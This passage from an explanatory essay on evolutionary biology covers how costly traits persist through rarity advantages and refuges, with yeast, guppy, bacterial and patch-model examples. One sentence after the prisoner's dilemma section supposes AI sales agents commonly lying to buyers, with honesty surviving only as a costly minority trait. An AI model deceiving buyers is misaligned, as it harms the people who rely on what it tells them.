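x(b − c/2) + (1 − x)(b − c) = b − c + xc/2,

and a cheater's is xb. The two are equal when

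x = (b − c)/(b − c/2).

With b = 1 and c = 0.4, the stable share of cooperators is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. If half the population cooperated, cooperators would gain 0.7 and cheaters 0.5, so cooperators would increase. If 90% cooperated, cooperators would gain 0.78 and cheaters 0.9, so cooperators would decline. Doubling c to 0.8 reduces the stable share to a third, and the share approaches zero as c approaches b.

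Sasaki and Okada (2015), in *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*, describe the path to this mixture with the replicator equation, in which a type's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. For the snowdrift game it becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(b − c) − x(b − c/2)].

The expression in square brackets is the cooperators' advantage over cheaters, and also the rate at which the cooperators' log odds change. It is positive when cooperators are rare and negative when they are common, whereas under steady selection it is a constant −s.

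In the example, a cooperator's gain rises from 0.6 to 0.8 as the share of cooperators increases, but a cheater's gain rises faster, from 0 to 1. Selection depends on the difference between the two gains, so cooperation has an advantage when rare, even though each cooperator would gain more among other cooperators.

The prisoner's dilemma has a different outcome. In its simplest version, a cooperator pays c to give the other player b and gets nothing back from its own effort. A cooperator's average gain is xb − c and a cheater's is xb, so cheaters gain c more whatever the share of cooperators. With the same numbers, that difference is 0.4, and the only stable share of cooperators is zero. Allen and Nowak (2013), in *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, trace the contrast to whether cooperators receive some of the benefit of their own work. If they receive none, cooperation should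 disappear unless some other mechanism supports it.

At the stable mixture in the snowdrift game, cooperators and cheaters each gain 0.75. Shovelling takes effort, but never being stuck behind the snow makes up for it. Cooperation is a costly trait only when more than 75% of the population cooperates. If nothing offsets a trait's disadvantage at any frequency, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the two types never do equally well, so rarity cannot shelter the trait.

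The same test applies to the AI sales agent that refuses to mislead buyers. If widespread lying made buyers check what agents told them, the few honest agents might win more sales, and honesty could persist in an intermediate share of agents.

### Sharing sugar in yeast

Baker's yeast plays something like a snowdrift game when it grows on sucrose, or table sugar. It prefers the simpler sugars glucose and fructose, and can get them by making invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose just outside the cell membrane. Allen and Nowak report that a cell captures only about 1% of the sugar it releases. The rest diffuses away, and any nearby cell can use it.

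In 2009, Jeff Gore and colleagues created a strain that makes no invertase and let it compete with one that does. In most cases the two strains converged on a stable mixture whose composition did not depend on their starting proportions.

Keeping just 1% of the sugar can make up for the growth a producer loses by making the enzyme, because a little extra sugar helps a cell most when it has almost none. Suppose each producer releases one unit of sugar and keeps 0.01, while the rest spreads evenly among all cells, and suppose making the enzyme reduces growth by 0.02. If growth were proportional to sugar, the retained sugar would add only 0.01 however common producers were, and they would die out. But if growth were the square root of the sugar a cell receives, a lone producer would gain 0.1, five times the growth it loses by making the enzyme. When nearly all cells were producers, the retained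 sugar would add only about 0.005. The two strains would grow equally fast when about 6% of cells were producers.

In this example, giving every cell another 0.1 units of free glucose would eliminate the producers, because the sugar they retained would never add more than about 0.015. In Gore's experiments with real yeast, extra glucose similarly reduced the stable share of producers and eventually eliminated them. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* (Zomorrodi and Segrè, 2017) reproduced this result with a computer model of yeast's metabolism. Without added glucose, producers won if the enzyme took few resources to make and they captured much of the sugar, while non-producers won if it took many resources or producers captured little. The strains coexisted in between. Adding glucose to the model turned all the conditions that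 had allowed coexistence into prisoner's dilemmas, so a richer environment can remove the shelter of a costly trait.

MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of "Cheats" and "Co-Operators" Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, measured how much making invertase slows growth. They grew producers and non-producers together on a limited supply of glucose, which prompts producers to make the enzyme even though there is no sucrose for it to split. Over 24 hours, the non-producers doubled 4% more times than the producers. When each strain grew alone on sucrose, producers doubled 0.56 times an hour and non-producers 0.46 times. Non-producers can take in sucrose directly, but they use it less efficiently.

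The researchers then put both strains on plates of sucrose jelly, with producers initially making up 20% to 80% of the cells. Each plate received 20 drops of yeast. On some plates every drop contained both strains, and on others each drop contained only one. In both arrangements, the rarer producers were, the better they did relative to non-producers. Based on fitted curves, the two strains did equally well when producers started at about 38% of the cells on plates with mixed drops and 46% on plates with separate drops. Separation helps producers because more of the glucose they release reaches other producers.

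MacLean and colleagues also found that cheaters can benefit the population as a whole. In the simple snowdrift game, everyone would gain 0.8 if all cooperated, compared with 0.75 at the stable mixture. But on the plates, the final number of cells was highest when both strains were present. When every cell makes invertase, glucose appears in a rush, and yeast uses glucose wastefully when it is plentiful. Producers also keep making the enzyme after the sucrose has run out. Replacing some of them with non-producers slows the release of glucose, so more of it goes into growth.

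As the researchers' model had predicted, mixtures lost their advantage at very low sucrose levels, where yeast wastes little glucose, and in well-shaken flasks, where all cells have similar access to sugar. The stable mixture was not the most productive one, though the model predicted that it would still outgrow producers alone. Producers do not need this group benefit to persist. The simple snowdrift game also predicts coexistence, even though its cheaters reduce the average gain.

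### When the population is too sparse

These models assume that only each type's share of the population matters, but the total number of cells can matter too. Alvaro Sanchez and Jeff Gore tracked both in a later yeast experiment, described by Allen and Nowak. When cells are sparse, there is little shared sugar, so producers benefit from the small amount they keep. As producers multiply, the shared sugar increases and the population grows. Non-producers then multiply faster because they do not spend resources making the enzyme, and the share of producers falls again. The population spirals towards a stable mixture in which fewer than 10% of the cells are producers.

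That small minority supported a population almost as dense and productive as one of producers alone. But if the experiment began with too few cells or too small a share of producers, there was not enough sugar and the population collapsed. Established mixtures also died out when the researchers suddenly diluted the cultures, while pure populations of producers survived. Negative frequency dependence can thus maintain a costly trait at a share that is adequate in ordinary conditions but too low for the population to survive a shock.

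Density can also determine whether the cheaters survive. In *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis*, a study of another yeast, some cells form clusters that settle quickly, and single cells can attach to the clusters and settle with them without the burden of forming one. The single cells do well at high density, where they often meet clusters, but struggle to persist at low density, where they meet fewer, even though they divide faster.

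### Predators that overlook rare prey

Being rare can be an advantage when enemies concentrate on whatever is common. Pathogens may evolve to infect the most common hosts, for example, and predators may learn to search for the most common prey. One of the clearest field tests used guppies, small fish whose males have inherited colour patterns that vary widely even within one pool. For *Frequency-dependent survival in natural guppy populations* (2006), Olendorf, Rodd and colleagues changed how common different patterns were in streams in Trinidad and measured how many males survived.

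The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Colorful, rare-patterned male guppies have survival advantage in the wild* describes 34 manipulations carried out over four years in 19 pools across three streams. At each site, the researchers chose two patterns and made each the rare one in half of the trials, to separate the effect of rarity from any advantage of a particular pattern. When they recaptured the fish after 15 or 17 days, 84% of the rare males had survived, compared with 69% of the common ones.

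By these figures, rarity could have offset a handicap that killed 18% of the males that would otherwise have survived. With that handicap, 69% of rare-patterned males would still have been alive at the end, the same proportion as among common males. As the pattern spread, its bearers would have lost the benefit of rarity, and the handicap would have become a net disadvantage.

The experiment did not establish why rare males survived. Predators may have been looking for the familiar pattern, or the males may have changed their behaviour when the mix of patterns changed. In *Consistent female preference for rare and unfamiliar male color patterns*, Valvo, Rodd and Hughes cite a later laboratory experiment in which a killifish that preys on guppies caught males with familiar patterns more efficiently, which supports the first explanation. Their own study of 11 wild populations found that females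 also pay more attention to males with rare or unfamiliar patterns. The survival and mating advantages might be connected, for instance if males with common patterns have to court more and so expose themselves to predators. But the females' preference for rare patterns was statistically independent of the level of predation in their population.

In *Frequency-dependent selection by wild birds promotes polymorphism in model salamanders*, Fitzpatrick, Shook and Izally (2009) tested the predator's role directly. They made clay salamanders with and without a stripe, glued half a peanut under each one and placed them in trays of leaf litter beside a wood in Tennessee. For six days they put out 45 unstriped models and 5 striped ones. On the seventh day they put out 25 of each, and birds attacked 16 unstriped models but only 6 striped ones. They then reversed the original proportions for six days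 and tested equal numbers again, and this time birds attacked 19 striped models and 11 unstriped ones. Because both forms were equally common on the test days, the difference must have come from what the birds had learned earlier.

The experiment took place at a single site, and the researchers saw only blue jays taking peanuts. Fitzpatrick and colleagues also note that in other studies, birds switched to attacking the rarer form when prey were very dense. Selection then becomes positively frequency-dependent, and the rare form is likely to disappear. Rarity also protects only features that predators notice, so a costly trait they cannot see benefits only while it happens to accompany a rare appearance.

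### When cooperators and cheaters merge

In the snowdrift game, each player either shovels or doesn't. Sasaki and Okada studied a version in which players can invest any amount from 0 to 1 and their investments change by small mutations. The benefit rises with the players' total investment, but more slowly as the total increases. Each player's cost depends only on their own investment.

In one simulation, half of a population of 10,000 players initially invested 1 and the other half invested nothing. This mixture would be stable if these were the only choices. But with small mutations, the two groups moved towards each other until everyone invested about 0.5.

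Under their payoff formulas, a full investor in the initial mixture who cuts back slightly loses benefit at a rate of 1.9 per unit of investment but reduces its cost at a rate of 2.6. A non-investor who starts to contribute gains benefit at a rate of 5.3 and incurs cost at a rate of 4.6. Both extremes therefore do worse than slightly more moderate variants. The average payoff also rises, from 2.65 in the initial mixture to 3.25 once everyone invests half.

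With other payoffs, the opposite happens. In a second simulation, a population that started by investing nothing evolved towards investing half and then split into full investors and non-investors. The outcome depends on how sharply the benefit and cost curves bend. If each additional unit of effort adds more cost than the last, the extremes always merge. If it adds less, they may merge or move apart.

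When the two types merge, only partial cooperation persists. A costly trait that comes in degrees may therefore weaken even where negative frequency dependence would have preserved an all-or-nothing version. The yeast strains could not easily merge in this way during the experiments because the non-producers lacked the invertase gene, so a mutation that slightly changed how much enzyme a cell made would have had no effect on them.

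### Telling a rarity advantage from other causes

Two forms can coexist without either benefiting from being rare. Falk, Webster and Rubenstein (2026), in *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, complain that biologists often fail to test, or even consider, other explanations. Each form might do better in a different part of the habitat, or individuals with two different versions of a gene might do better than those with two identical copies, which would keep both versions in the population.

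Changing conditions can also be mistaken for a rarity advantage. If wet years favour one form and dry years another, each will sometimes increase when rare, but only because the weather has changed. Christie and McNickle think such changes alone are unlikely to keep reversing in time to preserve both forms indefinitely. Conversely, a rarity advantage can look like ordinary selection for a better trait until the advantage shrinks as the type becomes common.

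Even when rarity causes the advantage, researchers need to know which group a type must be rare relative to. In many damselfly species some females look like males, which may spare them from excessive mating. If this works because males mistake them for other males, their advantage depends on how common they are compared with males. But if males learn to look for the most common kind of female, it depends on how common they are among females, and their resemblance to males is irrelevant. The two explanations therefore predict different stable proportions of male-like females.

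The most direct test is to vary each type's share of the population and see whether the type increases when rare. Christie and McNickle cite such an experiment on fruit flies, in which aggressive and non-aggressive flies each survived better when rare, at several population densities. Finding no advantage to rarity is less informative, because a short experiment may miss a weak effect or leave out the conditions that produce it.

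Knowing why a costly type persists helps predict what would eliminate it. If predators concentrate on common forms, a costly type that becomes scarce may recover wherever those predators hunt. But if it survives only because its competitor is absent from one part of the habitat, becoming rare will not help it recover once the competitor arrives there.

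## Refuges in space and time

A type that loses to a competitor or enemy wherever they meet can persist if it has a refuge, a place or time in which they do not meet. Three different spatial mechanisms can leave a weak type scattered in patches. The competitor may be unable to enter part of the habitat. Both types may live throughout the habitat but affect only their neighbours, so a trait's benefits stay near the individuals that carry it. Or the weaker type may reach empty ground and reproduce there before the stronger one arrives.

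The fate of a costly trait depends on the kind of refuge. A trait that slows its bearer's growth can persist in a place without competitors. Where benefits stay local, the trait may no longer be costly. A fast colonizer survives because of its speed, so a trait that slowed its spread could remove its only advantage.

### Places the enemy cannot reach

In the 1950s, the entomologist Carl Huffaker kept two species of mite on oranges in a laboratory. The six-spotted mite fed on the fruit, and a predatory mite fed on the six-spotted mite. In simple arrangements, the predators soon found the colonies, ate nearly all the prey and then starved.

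Huffaker then laid out 252 oranges, left only a twentieth of each one's surface exposed and put a maze of petroleum jelly between them. The jelly slowed the predators, which travelled on foot, but the prey could climb small wooden posts and float away on silk threads in the breeze from a fan. Both species now lasted through three cycles of growth and decline before the system collapsed. At any moment, some oranges held prey that the predators had not yet found. But no orange stayed safe for long, so the prey survived partly by spreading faster than the predators.

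A lasting refuge needs a condition the enemy cannot tolerate. Several species of Hawaiian honeycreeper, a group of small forest birds, survive mainly on cool upper slopes, where few of the mosquitoes that carry avian malaria can live. As the climate warms, the mosquitoes move uphill and the refuge shrinks.

In a complete refuge, a type does not have to match its competitor's growth. It only has to replace its own losses, including individuals that wander out and die. If it multiplies by g each year when uncrowded, and a fraction e of its members then leave for good, it persists when

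g(1 − e) > 1.

A population that grows by 10% a year can lose up to about 9% of its members in this way. If a costly trait reduced growth to 4%, the population could lose only about 3.8%. But as long as few individuals leave, the trait can persist even if a competitor outside the refuge grows by 50% a year.

Distance is a less reliable barrier than cold, because a single successful crossing may breach it. If the chance of a crossing is 1% a year, the refuge has a 37% chance of lasting a century, whether it is a remote island or a distant settlement in space. Once inside, the competitor excludes the residents as it would anywhere else.

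### Slow bacteria in private droplets

Bacteria that grow fast on sugar often waste some of it, so they make fewer cells from each gram. Microbiologists call this the rate–yield trade-off. Two strains of *Lactococcus lactis*, a cheesemaking bacterium, are an example. Strain NZ9000 turns glucose into lactic acid and gets two units of ATP, the molecule that powers a cell's chemistry, from each molecule of glucose. Strain NZ9010, which lacks a gene for making lactic acid, gets three units by another route but grows more slowly.

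Suppose a flask starts with equal numbers of a fast strain and a slow one, and the sugar runs out when the fast strain has doubled seven times and the slow strain five times. The fast strain then outnumbers the slow one by four to one. The slow strain uses sugar more efficiently but gains nothing from this, because the fast strain can eat whatever sugar it saves. Now suppose each cell starts alone in a droplet with enough sugar for 40 fast cells or 60 slow ones. Once growth has stopped in every droplet, the slow strain outnumbers the fast one by three to two, and the ratio of slow to fast cells increases by 50% with each new round of growth from single cells.

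Bachmann, Fischlechner and colleagues (2013) tested this idea in *Availability of public goods shapes the evolution of competing metabolic strategies*. They suspended tiny drops of water in oil so that each founding cell had its own food supply. When the cells had stopped growing, the researchers merged the drops, mixed and diluted the cells, and started another round. The slow but efficient NZ9010 gained on NZ9000 from one transfer to the next, but NZ9000 outcompeted it in a shared suspension.

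McCully, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes*, repeated the contest with droplets that have an oil shell and float in water. The starting mixture was about 80% NZ9010 cells. In the shared cultures, they moved 1% of the culture to fresh medium every 48 hours, and NZ9010 fell below 0.003% within two transfers. They broke open and refilled the droplets on the same schedule, and there NZ9010 made up 99.33% by the fourth transfer. With the same strains and sugar, slow growth went from being a costly trait in the shared cultures to part of a winning strategy in the droplets.

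Droplets can also help strains that are neither the fastest nor the most efficient, at least for a while. McCully and colleagues mixed the two *Lactococcus* strains with *Escherichia coli* and *Pseudomonas putida*. *E. coli* dominated with or without droplets because it grew faster and used its sugar more efficiently than the others. *P. putida*, which ranked second on both measures, often disappeared from shared cultures within 48 hours, but all four strains survived in droplets. The experiment covered only one round, and *E. coli*'s higher yield would presumably increase its share in every later one.

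### What the droplets reward

Giving cells private food can create an efficient strain as well as preserve one. The review *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* describes a longer experiment by Bachmann and colleagues in which repeated growth in droplets favoured a new mutant of *L. lactis*. A single mutation in its main glucose transporter slowed its sugar intake, and its metabolism shifted from the two-unit route to the three-unit one. The efficient metabolism did not last once the researchers returned the mutant to a shared culture, where faster and less efficient variants appeared and spread.

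Separation does not favour efficiency in every species. In *Selection for Cell Yield Does Not Reduce Overflow Metabolism in Escherichia coli*, Rabbers, Gottstein and colleagues (2021) grew *E. coli* in droplets for 53 rounds. When this species grows fast on glucose, it releases part of the carbon as acetate, which many biologists regard as waste. The mutant they studied most closely released as much acetate as its ancestor, although the researchers had expected the droplets to favour cells that burned glucose completely. It made 23% more cells than its ancestor, but they were 11% smaller. Another 25 rounds did not produce a strain that had stopped making acetate.

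Rabbers and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. *E. coli* can eat its acetate once the glucose is gone, whereas *L. lactis* cannot eat its own by-products. *E. coli* cells also shrink while they feed on acetate, so the same amount of material makes more cells. Selection in droplets favors whichever trait leaves the most living cells per droplet, which was a slow, efficient metabolism in *L. lactis* and small cell size in *E. coli*.

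The separation also has to be nearly complete. If cells fall into droplets at random, with an average of λ cells per droplet, the chance that a given cell shares its droplet is 1 − e^(−λ). That chance is about 10% at an average of 0.1, but 63% at an average of 1. *Invert emulsions alleviate biotic interactions in bacterial mixed culture* reports that droplets relieved the competition for a bacterium that suffers badly from an antagonist in ordinary culture. This happened when the researchers started with about a million cells per millilitre, but the benefit disappeared at higher densities, probably because both species then landed in the same droplets.

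A cell that starts alone in a droplet could still produce a faster mutant that takes over. Bachmann, Bruggeman and colleagues (2016) consider this unlikely in *Public goods and metabolic strategies* because a droplet rarely holds more than 100 cells. Frequent remixing keeps each group small and gives the most productive groups more places in the next round. If the droplets were as large as flasks, each would become a shared culture.

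Small groups can also protect strains that depend on each other. In *Population dynamics of microbial cross-feeding are determined by co-localization probabilities*, one strain of *L. lactis* released glucose and another broke down milk protein into usable fragments, and each needed what the other supplied. A cheater could use both products without supplying either, so it grew only in droplets that also contained cooperators. Over repeated rounds in droplets, the cooperators increased.

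### Partial mixing and coexistence

The droplets reversed which of the two strains of *L. lactis* won, but did not make them coexist. Coexistence is more likely when groups sometimes contain one type and sometimes several. Ernebjerg and Kishony (2011), in *Dynamic Phenotypic Clustering in Noisy Ecosystems*, modelled species that all eat the same food on separate patches. The species grow until the food runs out, mix, and then settle at random on new patches. In one simulation, fifteen species with different growth rates and efficiencies persisted together.

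Changes in total population size maintain the balance. When the population is small, most settlers have a patch to themselves, so efficient species leave the most offspring and the population grows. More settlers then share patches, which favours fast species. These waste food, so the population shrinks again. The model works only if no species is both faster and more efficient than the rest, because such a species would eliminate the others. Mixing must also occur only after the food has run out. If rain scattered the cells halfway through their growth, speed would matter more relative to efficiency.

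Ernebjerg and Kishony assume an infinite population in their model. A 15% variation in the share of cells that reached new patches made the abundance of individual species rise and fall by several orders of magnitude. No species died out in the model at that level of variation, but a real, finite population might not survive falling to such low numbers.

Experiments on fungi also suggest that cooperators and cheaters can coexist under partial mixing. *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* describes cultures in which neighbours were often unrelated. Cheaters evolved in all of them, but cooperators were still present after 31 transfers, and both types remained in every line but one after 41. When neighbours were close relatives, cooperators mostly shared their benefits with other cooperators, and cheaters did not take hold.

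Bacteria can form such neighbourhoods without oil or walls. In a biofilm, a layer of cells attached to a surface, daughter cells stay beside their mother and form clusters. Kreft (2004), in *Biofilms promote altruism*, simulated a thrifty strain and a wasteful one that grew twice as fast but made half as many cells from the same food. In well-stirred liquid, the wasteful strain always won because it grew faster at every concentration of food. In the biofilm, a single thrifty cell among nineteen wasteful ones eventually prevailed because the wasteful clusters around it deprived one another of food.

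Clustering sometimes failed to protect the thrifty strain. When Kreft placed ten cells of each strain alternately along the surface, the wasteful strain won. With only five of each, the clusters had more room and the thrifty strain won. With fifty of each, the thrifty strain could still spread outwards in wedges. Whether a trait that benefits neighbours helps or harms its bearers may therefore depend on their spacing.

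### Rock, paper and scissors on a plate

Local interaction can preserve a weak type even when no arrangement makes it the best competitor. In *Local dispersal promotes biodiversity in a real-life game of rock–paper–scissors*, Kerr, Riley and colleagues (2002) studied three strains of *E. coli*. One strain released a toxin and grew the slowest of the three. A sensitive strain died from the toxin but grew fastest without it. A resistant strain had altered surface proteins that kept the toxin out, but it grew more slowly than the sensitive strain because those proteins also help take up nutrients.

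Toxin producers killed sensitive cells, sensitive cells outgrew resistant cells, and resistant cells outgrew toxin producers, so each strain beat one rival and lost to the other.

The researchers grew all three strains together in three ways. In shaken flasks, any cell could meet any other. On one set of plates, they pressed a piece of velvet onto the bacteria and then onto a fresh plate, which copied the spatial pattern. On another set, they pressed the velvet down several times at different angles, which scrambled the pattern. All three strains survived only on the plates that kept their pattern. In the flasks and on the scrambled plates, the producers killed off the sensitive strain, and the resistant strain then outgrew the producers.

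The scrambled plates rule out the solid surface as the explanation. Cells on them lived on the same jelly as cells on the undisturbed plates, but their offspring did not stay near their parents. On the undisturbed plates, the toxin reached sensitive cells only at the edges of clumps. While producers advanced into one group of sensitive cells, another group could expand into resistant cells elsewhere.

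This differs from negative frequency dependence, because rarity alone did not help a strain. A few sensitive cells would increase among resistant ones but die among producers. The invasion test is also hard to apply, because one strain in any pair excludes the other, leaving no coexisting pair for the third to invade. The strains could therefore coexist only when all three were present.

### Reaching empty ground first

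A weaker competitor can also survive by continually moving on. The ecologists Richard Levins and David Culver proposed a model of this kind in 1971, and Tilman later extended it to many species. Imagine a landscape of identical patches. Species 1 is the stronger competitor and occupies a fraction p₁ of them. Species 2 occupies a fraction p₂. The fractions change as follows:

dp₁/dt = c₁p₁(1 − p₁) − mp₁

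dp₂/dt = c₂p₂(1 − p₁ − p₂) − mp₂ − c₁p₁p₂

The colonization rates c₁ and c₂ measure how fast each species sends out successful settlers, and m is the rate at which disturbance clears a patch. Species 1 can settle on any patch it does not already hold, including those held by species 2, while species 2 can settle only on empty patches. The last term in the equation for species 2 is the rate at which species 1 displaces it.

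Species 1 stops spreading when c₁(1 − p₁) equals m, which leaves it on a fraction 1 − m/c₁ of the patches. Putting that into the second equation, with p₂ close to zero, gives species 2 an invasion growth rate of

c₂m/c₁ − c₁.

This is positive only if c₂ exceeds c₁²/m. With c₁ = 0.2 and m = 0.1, the stronger species holds half the patches and the weaker one needs a colonization rate above 0.4, twice its rival's. Without a rival, any rate above 0.1 would be enough.

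| Colonization rate of the weaker species | Its growth rate when rare | Patches it holds in the long run | Patches left empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.05 | none | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0 | none | 50% |
| 0.5 | +0.05 | 10% | 40% |
| 0.8 | +0.20 | 25% | 25% |

The species in the third row could not persist with a trait that reduced its colonization rate by a fifth. A trait that weakened it only in direct contests would make no difference, because it already loses every contest in the model. This mechanism therefore shelters some costly traits completely and others hardly at all, depending on which part of the life cycle they impair.

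The weaker species also needs regular disturbance. If m fell to 0.05, the stronger species would fill three quarters of the patches, and the threshold for the weaker one would double to 0.8. Wayne Sousa found the same dependence in his 1979 study of boulders on the Southern California shore. Green algae and barnacles quickly colonized a boulder that waves had overturned, but red algae replaced them if the boulder then lay still long enough.

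Tilman and colleagues showed in 1994 that destroying habitat patches at random can eliminate the best competitor first, because it usually colonizes slowly. If a fraction D of the patches is permanently lost, species 1 can occupy only 1 − D − m/c₁. In the example, it dies out when half the patches are gone, while a species 2 with a colonization rate of 0.5 survives until the loss reaches 80%. A species confined to one fixed refuge dies out if that single place is destroyed.

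The model makes the strong assumption that a single settler of the stronger species immediately displaces an established resident. Some fungi and marine molluscs compete this way, but a tree seedling does not push out a full-grown tree. Wetherington and colleagues (2022), in *Ecological succession and the competition-colonization trade-off in microbial communities*, observed the basic pattern in bacteria. They introduced *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* at opposite ends of a row of tiny connected chambers. *E. coli* reached new chambers first and *P. aeruginosa* later took them over, but *E. coli* persisted in the row as a whole by continuing to move.

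### Good years that outlast bad ones

A refuge can also be a period of time. Many species do well in different years, but that alone does not protect the weaker one, since a bad year may erase its gains from a good one. The storage effect occurs when something preserves those gains through bad years. University of Arizona's *The Storage Effect* lists three requirements. Species must respond differently to the environment. A common species must face more competition in its good years, while a rare one can grow in its good years without crowding itself. And some life stage, such as a long-lived adult or a dormant seed, must withstand bad conditions.

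Chesson and Robert Warner described the effect in 1981 with what ecologists call the lottery model. Adults hold all the available space. Each year a fraction d of them die, and young animals or plants take the vacant places at random, so each species wins places in proportion to the young it produces. Let R be the number of young per adult of species 1 divided by the number per adult of species 2. When species 1 is rare, its population multiplies each year by

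1 − d + dR.

Suppose R is 3 in years that suit species 1 and 0.2 in years that suit species 2, and the two kinds of year alternate. If a tenth of the adults die each year, species 1 multiplies by 1.2 in a good year and by 0.92 in a bad one, so it grows by about 10% over two years. Species 2 also increases when rare, so the two coexist.

If every adult died after one season and there were no dormant seeds, species 1 would multiply by 3 one year and by 0.2 the next, shrinking by 40% every two years. In this example, it survives only if fewer than three quarters of the adults die each year. Species 1 also needs R to vary between years. If R stayed at its geometric average of about 0.77, the species would shrink by about 2% a year even with long-lived adults.

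According to the same formula, with 10% adult mortality, species 1 could lose up to about 35% of its young every year to a costly trait and still increase when rare. Without the trait, it would survive a drop in the frequency of good years as long as at least 31% of years were good. Below that share, its adults would die faster than young from good years could replace them. Harvesting adults or destroying dormant seeds could have the same effect even if the weather did not change.

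### When fragmentation weakens the advantage of being rare

Separation helps the bacteria on Kerr's plates, but it can harm types that persist because they are rare. Biologists usually study this with the island model, in which every small population exchanges migrants with all the others. *Fixation properties of subdivided populations with balancing selection* (2014) writes the change in a type's share xᵢ on island i as

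dxᵢ/dt = μ(xᵢ) + m(x̄ − xᵢ) + random change,

where μ is the effect of local selection, m is now the migration rate and x̄ is the average share across all islands. Migration pulls each island towards the average and can reintroduce a type that has died out there. A type disappears for good only when every island has lost it.

*Local negative frequency-dependence can decrease global coexistence in fragmented populations* (Devadhasan and Carja, 2025 preprint; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026) used this framework to compare islands where the locally rarer type had an advantage with islands where the types were equal and only chance changed their numbers. The advantage prolonged coexistence in a single mixed population, but when the population was fragmented, one type could take over all the islands sooner with the advantage than without it. The result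 also held in a version with many species.

Their explanation is that selection acts on a type's share of its island, whereas survival depends on its share of the whole landscape. When islands are small and migrants few, chance usually leaves each island with a single type. An immigrant of the other type then has an advantage because it is rare on that island, even if its type is common elsewhere. This helps immigrants of both types take over islands, which speeds up the random turnover of islands without favouring the type that holds fewer of them.

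In a model with islands of ten individuals, one individual at a time reproduces and its offspring replaces another at random. If the types are equally fit, a lone immigrant's descendants take over its island with a probability of 10%. If the logarithm of a type's relative fitness is instead 0.5 − x, where x is its share of the island, the immigrant starts with a fitness advantage of about 49%, and the probability rises to 17%. If each island returns to a single type before the next immigrant arrives, takeovers then happen 1.7 times as often, and the expected time until one type holds all the islands falls by about 40%.

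The outcome is worse for a type with a costly trait. Suppose the cost lowers its balance point from 50% to 30%, so that the logarithm of its relative fitness is 0.3 − x. In a large mixed population it would persist at 30%. On islands of ten, its immigrants take over a rival's island only 6% of the time, while the rival's immigrants take over one of its islands 34% of the time. The costly type still has an advantage on any island where it is very rare, but it loses islands about six times as often as it wins them, so it tends to disappear from the landscape.

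Small groups can reverse selection on other traits. *Population structure reverses selection of variants* models mutants that leave more offspring over a lifetime than their rivals but also reproduce and die faster. In groups of up to twenty, such a mutant was less likely to take over than a neutral one, and adding more groups reduced its chances further. In a single large population, its extra offspring gave it the usual advantage.

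*Nonmonotonic Effects of Migration in Subdivided Populations* (2013) found that when selection strongly favours coexistence, fragmented populations lose one type soonest, on average, at an intermediate migration rate. With almost no migrants, one type rarely replaces the other on an island, so both last a long time on separate islands. With many migrants, the islands behave like one large population, in which rarity protects both types. At intermediate rates, there are enough migrants to spread a winning type but too few to keep the islands mixed. Adding only a few links between isolated populations could therefore hasten the loss of one type, even if many links would prevent it.

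Evidence from nature is still limited. Devadhasan and Carja developed a statistical test for the effect and applied it to records of which bird species are present on each of Japan's Ryukyu Islands. Williams (2026) reports in *CMU Research Challenges Long-Held Ecological Belief of How Rare Species Survive* that they found an advantage for rare species on individual islands that did not necessarily extend across the whole chain. The test indicated that this local advantage had reduced the diversity of birds. But records of presence and absence do not show one species replacing another on an island, and nobody altered the birds' numbers or movements. The conclusion therefore depends on how well the model describes the archipelago.

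## Why a sheltered lineage can still lose its costly trait

A niche, an advantage when rare or a refuge can protect a type from its rivals without protecting every trait the type carries. Suppose a mutation removes a costly trait and changes nothing else. The new variant eats the same food as the original, gains as much from rarity and lives in the same refuge. Because their niches overlap completely, nothing offsets the disadvantage of carrying the trait, so the variant gradually replaces the original and the lineage survives without the trait.

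### The cheaper imitator

A variant that fills the same niche without the trait has a fitness advantage over the original. Suppose the trait reduces fitness by 5% each generation and the variant starts at one in a thousand individuals. Its log odds rise by about 0.05 each generation, so it makes up half the population after about 138 generations. After another 138, only one individual in a thousand still has the trait.

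The lineage may even become more common as it loses the trait. In the earlier example of a type that benefits from rarity, a trait that reduced fitness by 1% a generation lowered the type's stable share from 30% to 20%. If the benefit of rarity depends on the combined share of the variants with and without the trait, the lineage's share climbs back to 30% as an imitator without the trait spreads. Someone who tracked only the lineage's share would see it recover but miss the loss of the trait.

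Whether a sheltered lineage keeps its costly trait depends on what the trait does for its bearers in the shelter. The trait may give them access to the niche, so that a variant without it cannot live there. It may be tied to something useful that a variant cannot keep without it. Or it may be incidental, in which case a variant can drop it without losing any benefit.

### Traits that open the niche

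When the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* grows in an undisturbed tube of broth, oxygen runs short below the surface, and mutants called wrinkly spreaders arise within days. They overproduce cellulose and use it to build a mat on the surface. Spiers (2014), in *A Mechanistic Explanation Linking Adaptive Mutation, Niche Change, and Fitness Advantage*, attributes their success to the oxygen they reach there. Without the cellulose, a cell cannot build a mat on its own.

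The wrinkly trait seems to last only where the niche requires it. Cells on an agar plate are already exposed to air, so they don't need cellulose to reach it. *Wrinkly-Spreader Fitness in the Two-Dimensional Agar Plate Microcosm* describes smooth variants, similar to the original strain, that appear at the edges of wrinkly colonies after long incubation.

Copper tolerance in the monkeyflower *Mimulus guttatus* follows the same pattern. *Indirect Evolution of Hybrid Lethality Due to Linkage with Selected Locus* reports that 99.77% of 2,796 plants from a Californian copper mine tolerated high copper levels, compared with 8.7% of 1,440 plants from 15 populations within 40 kilometres. Any saving from lacking tolerance is useless to a plant if the soil poisons it. Tolerance may be rare away from the mine because it brings no benefit there, so the low figure does not prove that it is costly.

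A trait can also open up an unused resource. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015) describes a laboratory population of *Escherichia coli* that evolved the ability to eat citrate, which its medium had always contained. Cells without this ability could not compete for the citrate, but they survived beside the citrate-eaters for more than 10,000 generations on glucose and on carbon compounds that the citrate-eaters released, before eventually dying out.

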